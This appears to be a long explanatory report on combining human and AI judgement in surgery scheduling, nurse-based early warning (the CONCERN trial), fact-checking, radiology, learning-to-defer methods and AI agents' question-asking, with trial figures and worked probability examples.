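Suppose two surgeons have read a record that suggests an operation will take 10 minutes longer than usual. The first has also found something that will add 20 minutes, and the second something that will save 5, so the operation will take 25 extra minutes. The surgeons forecast 30 and 5 extra minutes, which average 17.5. The hospital then asks the first surgeon what the second will forecast. She doesn't know what the second found, so she answers 10, based on the record. Subtracting 10 from each forecast leaves the private findings, 20 and −5. Adding both to the record's 10 minutes gives 25.

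The same question could help with one surgeon and a model. In the scar-tissue example, a surgeon who forecasts 130 minutes might expect the model to forecast 105. The 25-minute difference equals her private information adjustment, provided that she reads the record the same way for both answers.

When many experts share clues in complicated ways, one extra question is not enough. Frongillo and colleagues proved that n experts need at most n well-chosen questions in total if their clues are independent and simply add up. With only d questions, the worst-case loss is a fraction 1 − d/n of the improvement from full pooling, which is half for ten experts and five questions. The hospital can encourage honesty by paying for accuracy, scoring some answers against the outcome and others against the colleague's answer.

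The theory assumes that all the experts know how the clues are distributed, which is close to Aumann's shared prior. Some of the questions also require long chains of reasoning, such as what one expert expects a second to expect of a third. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, had AI agents with private clues trade in prediction markets, where prices reflect traders' forecasts. The agents pooled their information well in easy cases but struggled when they had to reason more than two levels deep about each other. Earlier experiments had found a similar limit in people. Newer models did better in the easier cases but not in the hardest.

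### Tests so far

No published trial appears to have tested the full exchange between people and a model. Both papers by Collina and colleagues are purely mathematical. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) tested the first part of such an exchange in an experiment. Participants looked at a photo of a face and stated the probability that the person was over 21. They then saw an AI system's prediction and could revise their answer, but the AI system did not respond to their answers.

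People may find it hard to meet the calibration condition. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) notes that people are typically not good at stating their confidence in a calibrated way, so its analysis uses only their decisions.

Shi and colleagues tested the exchange with pairs of AI agents. Each agent saw half the cells of a maze, and the two took turns sending messages about the next move. The researchers tested four OpenAI models, from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5.4-mini, on 30 mazes. For three of the models, sending probabilities worked no better than sending a single proposed move. The researchers then trained a small program on 100 other mazes to correct each stated probability, using that probability and the previous message. With this correction, every model's average success rate after four rounds was at least double its rate with uncorrected probabilities.

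Some of this improvement had little to do with pooling information. The correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, replacing forecasts that favoured up or left worked about as well as the correction. For GPT-5, the correction did slightly better than this rule.

A hospital could correct doctors' answers in the same way. Suppose a doctor stays too close to the model's forecast of 30%, answering 40% when her evidence supports 45% and 20% when it supports 15%. The system can use past cases to correct this, as it can a surgeon's consistent bias. Shi and colleagues proved that such a correction works for any consistent distortion, as long as different beliefs still lead to different answers. The correction cannot recover what the doctor knows if she repeats the model's 30% every time.

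Doctors may also have reasons not to change their answers. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (Lukyanov, 2026) is a mathematical study of forecasters who worry that changing their minds will make them look less competent. Learning that a colleague agrees can lead them to ignore new evidence. Under certain conditions, the best policy is to show them some of the agreements and none of the disagreements before they revise. In one example, this gave about three more correct decisions per thousand than showing everything. A doctor might also ignore new evidence after learning that a model agrees with her, which would undermine an exchange that always shows her the model's forecast.

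### If the system stops and decides

In the original protocol, the exchange continues until the two sides agree, so neither has the last word. A hospital that gives the model the final say could instead stop after a fixed number of rounds and use the model's latest forecast. *Collaborative Prediction* takes this approach, and its final forecast is at least as accurate on average as those in any earlier round.

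Stopping early may therefore miss improvements but should not make the forecasts worse than they were at the start. In the stomach-pain example, the hospital loses nothing by stopping after the third step, because in the fourth the doctor only comes to agree with the model. If it stopped after the first step, it would not use anything she knows.

This protection requires both the model and the doctor to be calibrated. If only the model is, its reply will on average be at least as accurate as the doctor's last forecast, but that forecast may have been less accurate than the model's first one. The hospital can reduce this risk by fitting the final formula to past cases and including the model's first forecast as an input.

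The hospital must also keep observing outcomes, which is hard if its decisions affect which outcomes it sees, as with the patients whom emergency doctors sent home. Like the surgeons who give adjustments, the doctor must keep answering honestly even though she knows the model will decide.

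## Hospital nurses: reading concern from the way records are kept

A hospital can learn what staff know without asking them for a forecast. A worried nurse comes back sooner to check on a patient, and each check leaves an entry in the electronic record. The CONCERN early warning system (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses) uses these entries to estimate, every hour, how likely a patient is to get seriously worse.

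### What nurses notice

Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, report that nurses often recognise a patient's decline by intuition rather than from routine measurements. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, give examples such as a patient who becomes slightly confused, or whose blood pressure takes longer to recover after a nurse turns them in bed.

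The measurements can even hide a patient's decline. If blood oxygen starts to fall, the nurse gives more oxygen and the reading stays normal. Nurses often add a comment beside the reading to alert the doctor, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021). But the trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, points out that doctors move between units and have little time to read nurses' records.

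A hospital could ask nurses how worried they are. In *The fifth vital sign?* (2019), Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues had nurses at the Mayo Clinic rate their worry on a five-point scale at the start of each shift and whenever it increased. These ratings improved predictions of who would need intensive care within 24 hours, but they also add to nurses' paperwork. An earlier study listed on Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* page found that nurses already entered about one item of data a minute.

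### From entries to a score

CONCERN mostly counts entries and ignores the values in them. The 2021 version counted 15 types of nurses' actions, such as measuring heart rate or writing a comment. It counted each type separately at common and uncommon times of day, which made 30 inputs. Another 21 inputs recorded whether nurses' notes mentioned topics such as chest pain or general concern, and four covered timing, such as the day of the week and how long the patient had been in hospital.

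| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| More frequent checks | A nurse measures vital signs every two hours when the unit requires it every six |
| Checks at unusual times | A nurse takes a stable patient's temperature in the middle of the night |
| Optional comments | A nurse explains an oxygen reading that looks normal |
| Changes in medication | A nurse withholds a heart drug because the patient's pulse has dropped from its usual 90 to about 60 |

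The examples of frequent checks and the withheld drug come from *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024), the supplement to the published trial.

The developers trained the model on 217,166 past hospital stays, using each patient's previous 24 hours of records to predict a serious event in the next 24. The model combines many decision trees and takes account of the patient's situation, so it can score someone who has been in intensive care for five hours on a Friday night differently from someone on an ordinary ward. Every hour, it gives each patient a green (low), yellow (increased) or red (high) risk score.

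The score appears as a coloured icon in the patient list that nurses, doctors and other prescribers see when they log in. It does not interrupt them with an alarm. They can click the icon to see which patterns raised the score and how it has changed over up to 72 hours.

The CONCERN model calculates a patient's risk and sets the colour automatically. Nurses supply the evidence through their records, but they don't choose the colour or how the model weights each pattern. Clinicians still decide on treatment, and can order tests, move the patient to intensive care or do nothing. The trial did not change the hospitals' rules for responding to a decline.

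### What the patterns add to vital signs

Nurses' extra checks may contain information that the measurements themselves lack. Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues compared CONCERN with MEWS and NEWS, two widely used scores that add points for abnormal vital signs. When they put all three scores into one statistical model, a red CONCERN score was associated with 6.69 times the rate of serious events, compared with 1.74 times for a high MEWS score and 1.59 times for a high NEWS score.

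A red CONCERN score was also about as strong a sign of an event 48 hours later as a high MEWS or NEWS score was of an event 6 hours later. The developers base their claim that CONCERN predicts decline 42 hours earlier on this comparison. The claim does not mean that the system identified each patient 42 hours sooner.

The comparison probably makes CONCERN look better than it is, because the serious events included emergency calls to a rapid response team and unplanned transfers to intensive care. A worried nurse may both check a patient more often and call the team, so the checks would predict the call even if the patient was in no danger.

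*Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by predicting only deaths and cardiac arrests. It used records of 63,285 intensive care patients from a database covering 208 US hospitals, and made each prediction 12 hours before the event or discharge. The F-measure in the table combines the other two columns into one number, and higher is better.

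| Information used | Share of events predicted | Share of warnings that were correct | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs (MEWS) | 24% | 12% | 0.16 |
| How often nurses made entries | 23% | 19% | 0.19 |
| Both | 28% | 26% | 0.25 |

Combining vital signs with record-keeping patterns worked best, but some of the improvement over vital signs alone may have come from how the models were built. MEWS, the vital-signs score, used its standard points and a fixed cut-off, while the researchers fitted the combined model's weights to past patients. A fairer test would also fit the weights for vital signs alone. The study used a simpler model than CONCERN and covered only intensive care, where nurses check everyone often.

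Frequent checks may also reflect other people's knowledge. In CODEX Learning Hub's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher not involved in the trial, points out that a relative may have raised the alarm or a doctor may have asked for more information. This matters little to a hospital that only wants a good forecast, but it means the score doesn't measure nurses' judgement alone.

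### The trial

*Nature Medicine* published the trial of CONCERN in April 2025. The trial ran in four hospitals from two health systems in the north-eastern United States, for a year in each system between October 2020 and October 2022. Rossetti and colleagues randomly chose 37 of 74 hospital units where staff could see the score. Staff in the other units gave their usual care without it. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays by adults and left out patients in palliative care and those who had asked not to be resuscitated.

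The table shows the numbers from the 2024 preprint. A hazard ratio compares how quickly events happen in two groups, and a ratio below 1 means they happened less often with CONCERN. The ratios adjust for factors including age, other illnesses and time in intensive care.

| First event during the stay | With CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
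|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 0.644 (0.532 to 0.778) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 0.925 (0.861 to 0.993) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 1.249 (1.093 to 1.426) |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 (0.37%) | 128 (0.46%) | 0.843 (0.658 to 1.080) |

The hazard ratios correspond to a 35.6% lower risk of death, a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and a 24.9% higher risk of an unplanned transfer. The difference in cardiac arrests could be due to chance. There were about four fewer deaths per 1,000 stays, or one death avoided for every 250 patients, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

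Rossetti and colleagues also report that stays were 11.2% shorter with CONCERN, but their other figures imply a smaller reduction. The average stay was 6.6 days with CONCERN and 7.2 days without it. The adjusted ratio was 0.914 (0.902 to 0.926), an 8.6% reduction.

### More transfers and fewer deaths

The simplest explanation for the extra transfers is that doctors acted sooner. A red score may prompt them to move a patient to intensive care while treatment can still prevent a cardiac arrest or death. A later analysis of 54 trial patients with sepsis, summarised by Columbia University, found that those who moved sooner after their score rose were less likely to die. All the patients who moved more than 36 hours after the rise died. This group is very small, and the patients who moved late may have differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence that the delay itself was harmful.

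How the trial counted deaths may explain part of the pattern. In each group, the counts for the four kinds of event and for patients discharged alive without one add up exactly to the number of stays, so each stay appears only under its first event. A patient who moved to intensive care and later died counts as a transfer. Moving more patients before they die would therefore reduce recorded deaths even if intensive care saved none of them.

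This probably does not explain most of the reduction. At the usual-care rates, the CONCERN group would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers, but it had 133 fewer deaths and only 58 more transfers. The share of stays with any of the four events also fell, from 8.4% to 6.9%. Another analysis of the trial found that patients transferred from CONCERN units were less likely to die in hospital than those transferred from usual-care units. That is encouraging, although the death rate after transfer would also fall if doctors started transferring patients who were less seriously ill.

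Some of the extra transfers may have been unnecessary, and each one takes up an intensive care bed. Liu, a physician who reviewed the trial for JournalFeed, recommends that hospitals increase their intensive care capacity before adopting such a system.

### The system and the nurses' signal

The trial is good evidence that showing staff the CONCERN score, along with the accompanying training, improved patients' outcomes. It cannot show how much of the improvement came from using nurses' behaviour, because no unit had the same display with a score based only on vital signs. Staff might have benefited from any reasonably accurate score that the whole team could see.

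Other alert systems have had mixed results. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, describes a study by Nahass and colleagues of a different AI system that automatically called the rapid response team. Deaths were lower after hospitals introduced it, so CONCERN is not the only system associated with lower mortality. But the study found only an association, and other changes might have contributed.

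Accurate alerts do not always help. In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients* (2013), 10.4% of patients with an alert died, compared with 1.2% of those without one, but telling a nurse about the alert did not reduce deaths or transfers to intensive care. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* sent alerts for 571 patients to the rapid response team, and about 18% of patients moved to intensive care whether or not the team received them.

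CONCERN may have done better partly because it passes information to people who lack it. The nurse who makes the extra checks already knows something is wrong, but the doctor may not. An alert might not tell the nurse much, but a red icon on the doctor's screen could prompt the two of them to talk. Hospitals could test this by showing some units a score based on vital signs and others the CONCERN score, with the same display and training for both.

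### When record-keeping changes

Nurses' entries are useful to the model because making them takes effort. For example, Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues found that how often nurses recorded respiratory rate was a consistently strong signal, and noted that it is the only vital sign nurses measure by hand in patients who are not on a ventilator. Anything that changes how much effort an entry takes, or why nurses make it, can change what the entry means.

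Suppose 50 of every 1,000 patients will get seriously worse, and a simple model predicts which ones using only whether a nurse recorded extra checks. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens when record-keeping changes but patients do not.

| Situation | Extra checks recorded: 50 patients who get worse | Extra checks recorded: other 950 | Risk with extra checks | Risk without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
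| When the model was trained | 30 | 90 | 25% | 2.3% |
| Understaffed unit records half as many | 15 | 45 | 25% | 3.7% |
| Nurses record extra checks more readily | 40 | 360 | 10% | 1.7% |
| Machines record frequent checks for everyone | 50 | 950 | 5% | no such patients |

The model would still forecast 25% for anyone with extra checks. In the understaffed unit, that forecast would be correct, but the model would miss 35 of the 50 patients instead of 20. If nurses recorded checks more readily, the model would give four times as many false alarms. In that case, retraining could correct the forecasts. When machines record everyone equally often, retraining cannot help because the entries no longer distinguish one patient from another.

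Gleason notes that on busy shifts, nurses may check patients on time but enter the results hours later. A model can detect entries made in batches, but it still receives the information late, possibly when patients are most ill. Recording habits also differ between units and between nurses in the same unit.

Nurses may also change their behaviour once they know that the model uses their entries. A nurse who has failed to persuade a doctor to come could record extra checks to turn the icon red. Gleason thinks this might be good, since it gives nurses an effective way to show concern. But the score would then depend partly on what nurses want the doctor to do, much as a surgeon might give a low estimate because she wants a fuller list. The score could also reinforce itself if a red icon leads staff to check the patient more often and those checks keep the icon red.

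The researchers originally planned to update the model every three months, in case nurses changed how they kept records. After a check at the first health system found that the model still worked well, they used the same version throughout. This suggests that behaviour did not change much in the first year, but nurses might respond differently once such a score is routine.

A hospital could use the same time stamps to monitor its staff, for instance to find nurses who check patients late. In simulations with 17 nurses and 6 doctors, participants liked that the system used nurses' records, though some worried that it would lead staff to spend more time on computers and less with patients. The reported themes did not include objections to being monitored. Nurses might object if managers used the data to judge their performance, and they would then have a reason to make entries that look good.

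### New hospitals and AI-written notes

The CONCERN team is now studying the system in five US health systems and adapting it for emergency departments and children's wards, with funding until January 2027. In 97% of 265 cases at a rural hospital, the score agreed with experts who reviewed the patients' records. This suggests that the method can work elsewhere, but the project's page lists no second randomised trial.

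Nurses' records may also be more or less useful for some patients, such as those who cannot easily tell a nurse how they feel. In a further analysis of the original trial, the reduction in deaths was larger among patients whose main language was not English, with a hazard ratio of 0.419 (0.287 to 0.610). The researchers do not know why.

*Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Clinical Pages* took the same approach with the short messages that staff send to each other's pagers, and its model predicted decline better than a common warning score. But *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, a 2026 follow-up, found that staff had sent no message about the patient in the 24 hours before 12.6% of 5,114 serious events, and none in the six hours before more than half of them. A hospital should therefore not treat the lack of a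 message as evidence that a patient is safe.

Automation could weaken the signal in nurses' entries and notes. Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues expected monitors to send more measurements straight to the record, so nurses would enter fewer by hand. They thought nurses would add more comments instead, and planned to adapt the model to use them. But AI tools now help to write the notes too. *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026) discusses ambient documentation software, which listens to conversations with patients and drafts the notes.

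*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes a fictional nurse, a composite of real ones, who spends much of her shift looking for errors in AI-written summaries. If software drafts a note, a phrase such as "general concern" may appear because the software often uses it, or be missing because the nurse never said her worry aloud. Her corrections could become a new signal, but a model trained on older notes would not have learned to use them.

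No published study appears to have measured how AI-written notes affect CONCERN's accuracy. A hospital could find out by running the model on both AI-written and nurse-written notes before it changes how nurses keep records. If the signal disappears, the hospital may have to ask nurses directly how worried they are, as the Mayo Clinic did.

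## Fact-checking: choosing which cases need a person

Asking people takes up their time, so an organisation with thousands of cases has to choose which ones to ask about. A social network that labels posts as true or false could let an AI system label most of them and send only the doubtful ones to human fact-checkers. The difficulty with this approach, called selective automation, is working out which labels a person would improve.

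### When an answer is worth its cost

The basic rule is to consult a person when the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the burden of asking. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), AI agents followed this rule when deciding whether to question a user in four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and flight booking. The rule did at least as well as confidence thresholds tuned by hand for each task.

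As in emergency triage, asking a person is useful only if the answer could change the decision. Suppose a fact-checker is right 80% of the time, on true and false statements alike, and her mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Her answer then multiplies or divides the odds that a statement is true by four (80/20). If the model gives a statement a 95% chance of being true, the odds are 19 to 1. If she says it is false, they fall to 4.75 to 1, or 83%. The system would label the statement true whichever answer she gave, so there is no reason to ask her.

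If the model gives 60%, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and her "false" lowers them to 0.375 to 1, or 27%. The system now changes the label. It follows her whichever answer she gives, so its accuracy rises from 60% to 80%.

| Model's probability that the statement is true | If she says "true" | If she says "false" | Accuracy without asking | Accuracy with asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 83% | 95% | 95% |
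| 85% | 96% | 59% | 85% | 85% |
| 70% | 90% | 37% | 70% | 80% |
| 60% | 86% | 27% | 60% | 80% |

Asking the fact-checker improves accuracy only when the model's confidence is below 80%. If a wrong label costs £10 and her time costs £1.50 per statement, asking her is worth the money only when it improves accuracy by more than 15 percentage points. The system should therefore send her only the statements for which the model's confidence is below 65%.

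This changes if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If labelling a false statement true is nine times as bad as the reverse, the system should label a statement true only when the probability that it is true is above 90%. Asking a person is then useful at 95%, where an answer of "false" would change the label, but useless at 60%, where an answer of "true" would raise the probability only to 86%.

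To use the rule, the designer has to know how accurate people are on each kind of case. Real fact-checkers may do worse on difficult statements, or check less carefully once they have seen the model's prediction.

### Measuring how well people use a prediction

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured this in an online experiment with about 3,500 people in the United States. The results below come from the paper's August 2026 version. Participants judged statements based on Wikipedia, 65% of which were true. For each statement, they saw an AI system's probability that it was true and a link to a Google search, then gave their own probability. The researchers counted answers above 50% as "true". Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance to win $20 that increased with their accuracy.

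The AI predictions came from GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment took place in 2024. The researchers calibrated them against the correct answers. The model had no internet access, so participants could look up facts that it could not.

In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and always saw the AI's prediction. They got 73.5% right, almost the same as the AI's 73.3% alone. But people and the AI did well on different statements. The table compares them at several levels of the AI's prediction.

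| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy of following the AI | Accuracy of people who see this prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 65% | 65% | 67% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

Agarwal and colleagues call the last column V(x), where x is the AI's prediction. The designer chooses a policy by comparing V(x) with the accuracy of following the AI, which is the larger of x and 1 − x. People did better when the prediction was between 33% and 69%, so the system should send them those statements and decide the rest itself. In the researchers' later calculations, about 45% of statements fell in this range.

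V(x) already includes the effects of skill, laziness and distrust of AI on how often people are right, so the designer does not need a theory of how people think. Economists call such a measure a *sufficient statistic*, because it contains everything about people's behaviour that the designer needs to choose which cases need a person.

The same curve can predict the results of policies that nobody has tried. Suppose the system hides its predictions and tells people only that 57% of the statements they receive are true. Their predicted accuracy is V(0.57), or 64%. This assumes that accuracy depends only on the probability people learn, not on how the system words it or which statements it groups together. The assumption would fail if, for instance, statements that are easy for the AI are also easy for people.

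V(x) also shows whether to give people exact predictions or vaguer ones. For example, the system could mix statements with predictions of 40% and 60% and tell people "50%" for all of them. That would help only if V(0.5) were higher than the average of V(0.4) and V(0.6), as might happen if exact predictions made people stop trying. In this experiment V(x) was roughly bowl-shaped, so exact predictions were at least as good as vaguer ones.

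### Five policies compared

In the second stage, 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each of five policies, in random order. The table compares their results with the predictions from the first stage. It also includes full automation, which needed no participants.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI predictions | 67.3% | 68.9% |
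| People decide everything and see the AI's predictions | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough predictions | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI decides everything | not applicable | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its predictions | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its predictions | 75.1% | 74.9% |

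Selective automation was the most accurate. When people saw the AI's predictions, it was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than full automation and 2.6 points more accurate than having people decide every case with the AI's help.

Showing people the predictions under selective automation raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. People received only the statements for which the AI's predictions were uncertain, and they learn little from a prediction of 45% or 60%. When people judged every statement, the predictions raised their accuracy by 3.5 points, because they also saw the confident predictions.

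Selective automation also saved time. When people decided every statement with the AI's help, they spent an average of 45 seconds on each. With selective automation, the average over all statements, including those the AI decided, was 20 seconds. This fell to 16 seconds when the system did not show its predictions and sent people slightly fewer statements.

The forecasts were least accurate for people working without AI predictions, who did 1.6 points better than expected. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because the statements the AI was confident about were also somewhat easier for people.

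### Overconfidence and effort

Someone who used the AI's predictions perfectly would do at least as well as the AI on average, because they could always repeat its answer. Automating the cases where the AI was confident therefore improved accuracy only because people moved too little towards its prediction. They may have trusted the AI too little or themselves too much.

The problem was mainly that people were overconfident in their own information. In fact, 29% of the statements that first-stage participants called definitely false were true, and 16% of those they called definitely true were false. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's underuse of the AI's prediction would raise it by only 0.1. These estimates rely on a model of how people combine information, but choosing the policy did not require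 that model.

People also made less effort when the AI's prediction was more certain, spending about 40% less time on a statement with a prediction of 100% than on one with a prediction of 50%. The lower effort made their own information only slightly worse on average, so it explains little of automation's advantage.

### What a newer model leaves for people

Agarwal and colleagues then used the same curve to estimate the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, which could also search the web. By itself, it judged 86.4% of statements correctly. The best policy would still send people 13.9% of statements, but would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for GPT-4o on the same sample. Letting people decide every case with the new model's help would lower accuracy to 83.0%.

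People had an advantage over GPT-4o partly because they could search the web, which the newer GPT-5.6 Sol can also do. Even without web access, GPT-5.6 Sol got 80.4% of statements right, and people would add only about 0.7 percentage points. It was rarely unsure, and most of the statements it would send to people were near the edge of the range where people do better.

The estimate involved no new participants, so it assumes that people would respond to the newer model's predictions as they did to GPT-4o's. It probably also understates the newer model's accuracy, because when the researchers checked 20 of that model's apparent errors, the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

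### Radiologists with patient histories

The fact-checkers had no special knowledge of the statements, but *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied people who had information that the AI lacked. The researchers asked 227 professional radiologists to judge chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They also gave the radiologists, at random, the AI's predictions, the patient's history, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, an academic model from 2019, used only the X-ray.

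The correct answer was the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, who saw both the X-ray and the history. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the history reduced radiologists' average error by 4%, but some of that improvement may be due to the specialists having read the same history.

Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve radiologists' accuracy on average, although it moved their answers closer to the AI's. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but uncertain predictions made radiologists less accurate. Uncertain predictions had barely helped the fact-checkers, but had done them no harm.

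The difference probably comes from correlation neglect, the mistake of counting shared evidence twice. The radiologists and the AI looked at the same X-rays, but the radiologists' answers fitted a model in which they treated the AI's prediction as separate evidence. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, although they would have lowered them if they had allowed for the overlap.

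Radiologists also gave the AI too little weight. On a scale where 1 is the correct weight for each source, the researchers estimated that radiologists gave the AI's evidence 0.26 and their own 0.88, while the fact-checkers gave the AI's 0.8 and their own 1.6. Suppose there is a 50% chance beforehand that a patient has a condition or that a statement is true. If the AI's evidence points to 80% and the person's own, independent evidence points to 20%, the correct answer is 50%. With these weights, a radiologist would say 30% and a fact-checker 25%. Both stay too close to their own view, the radiologist mainly by discounting the AI and the fact-checker mainly by overrating their own evidence. This may be because professionals know how good they are but distrust outside advice, while amateurs are more open to advice but overestimate themselves.

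The best policy for the X-rays therefore gave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who did not see its prediction. The right division depends on the cost of missing a condition. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If the cost is very high, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases. Compared with having radiologists read everything, the most accurate division would reduce mistakes and save an average of $4.90 per case, when each reading costs roughly $10.

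### Learning to defer

Computer scientists have worked on the same problem, which they call *learning to defer*, since the late 2010s. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel's *Predict Responsibly* (2018) trained a model together with a rule for passing cases to a person. Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) gave a training method whose learned rule approaches the best possible one as the amount of training data grows.

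The best rule passes on a case x when

P(person is right | x) > P(model is right | x).

A system that has learned to defer sends a person the cases she is more likely than the model to get right, rather than every case the model is unsure about. Suppose the model is 70% sure about two statements, one on cricket and one on chemistry, and the fact-checker is right about 85% of cricket statements but only 60% of chemistry ones. A confidence threshold would treat the two statements alike, but a system that has learned to defer would send her only the cricket one. To learn this, the system needs past cases with both the correct answer and the person's answer, which can be expensive to collect.

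Later methods deal with missing answers from experts, limits on each person's workload and teams of several experts. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) considers systems that have only a few example decisions from the people they rely on. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) extends the method to advice that depends on the expert, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) extends it to experts whose behaviour changes over time.

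Earlier work of this kind usually treated a person's accuracy as fixed, but it can change with what the system shows them. In the fact-checking experiment, people's accuracy without AI predictions was a poor guide to their accuracy when they saw those predictions. For statements the AI rated likely false, data from unaided people predicted 61% accuracy, but people who saw a rough prediction got 73% right, as V(x) had predicted.

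The system could also show people selected facts about the case instead of a prediction. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) tested this in a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes. The algorithm highlighted up to ten facts for each home, favouring surprising ones. The error was less than half of what it was when the algorithm always showed the same ten facts, and was also lower than when it showed all 43. The simulated decision-makers followed a simple formula, so the result still needs testing with real people.

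### Who decides the cases that people receive

Under selective automation, the person who receives a case usually decides it. The AI classified some statements without any say from the fact-checkers, who had the final say over the rest. Under the most automated policy, the emergency doctors would also have had the final say over the one group of patients left to them. A system could instead put people's answers into a formula, as in surgery scheduling.

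If people answer only "true" or "false", this may make no difference. In the example of the fact-checker who is right 80% of the time, asking her is useful only when the model is less than 80% sure, and in all those cases the best formula follows her answer.

A formula can combine the model's prediction with a person's judgement more accurately when the person also says how sure they are. Suppose the model gives a statement a 65% chance of being true, while the fact-checker's own evidence gives 45%. If she decides without seeing the prediction, she will label the statement false. If the two sources are independent and the starting odds are even, combining them gives odds of 1.86 × 0.82 = 1.52, or a 60% chance that the statement is true.

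In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the best formula for combining the AI's predictions with people's stated probabilities would be right 75.3% of the time. Selective automation reached 74.9%, so people could keep the final say on uncertain statements with almost no loss of accuracy. The formula would also have needed a person's answer for every statement.

A formula may be more useful with radiologists. Accuracy, measured as the chance that a patient with a condition gets a higher score than one without it, was 0.85 for the AI alone and 0.88 for a formula that also used the radiologist's answer. Because this comparison is with the AI alone, it does not show how much a hospital would lose by letting radiologists decide the cases it sends them. According to both studies, people might also change their answers strategically if they knew a formula would combine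 them with the AI's.

### AI agents that ask for missing facts

AI agents now face the same choice about when to ask. An agent writing software may not have been told what the program should do with an empty field. It can search for the answer, guess, or ask the person who assigned the task. Unlike the fact-checkers, this person does not have to make the decision, only supply the missing fact so the agent can continue.

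Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested how well agents choose when to ask a person. They gave agents 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five important details deliberately removed or made unclear. Agents could ask questions, and a language model standing in for a person answered any that were about one of these details. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent solved at least once in three attempts.

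| Model | Database tasks, all details given | Database tasks, agent must ask | Programming tasks, all details given | Programming tasks, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |

The agents could do most of the work but often failed to ask for what they needed. On the database tasks, GPT-5.4 asked about only 23% of the problem details, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 61%. Many questions were also irrelevant. An agent had to resolve every problem detail to pass. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions about more of the missing details, it asked better questions and solved more tasks, including in the domain it had not trained on.

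AI models differ widely in how often they ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models in 100 sessions each, using office tasks with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. According to The Decoder, Anthropic found that in everyday use its coding agent Claude Code stops to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it.

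Newer models still often ask about the wrong things. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users restated 74 web tasks in their own words, sometimes leaving out requirements. Across nine models, the average share of requirements met fell from 69% to 44%. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about something the user had left out.

Asking more questions would not have fixed every failure. In 60% of the cases where restating the task lowered the score, the agent had acted on what the user asked for but still got a requirement wrong. Making GPT-6 Astra, one of the nine models, ask a question did not recover the lost performance either.

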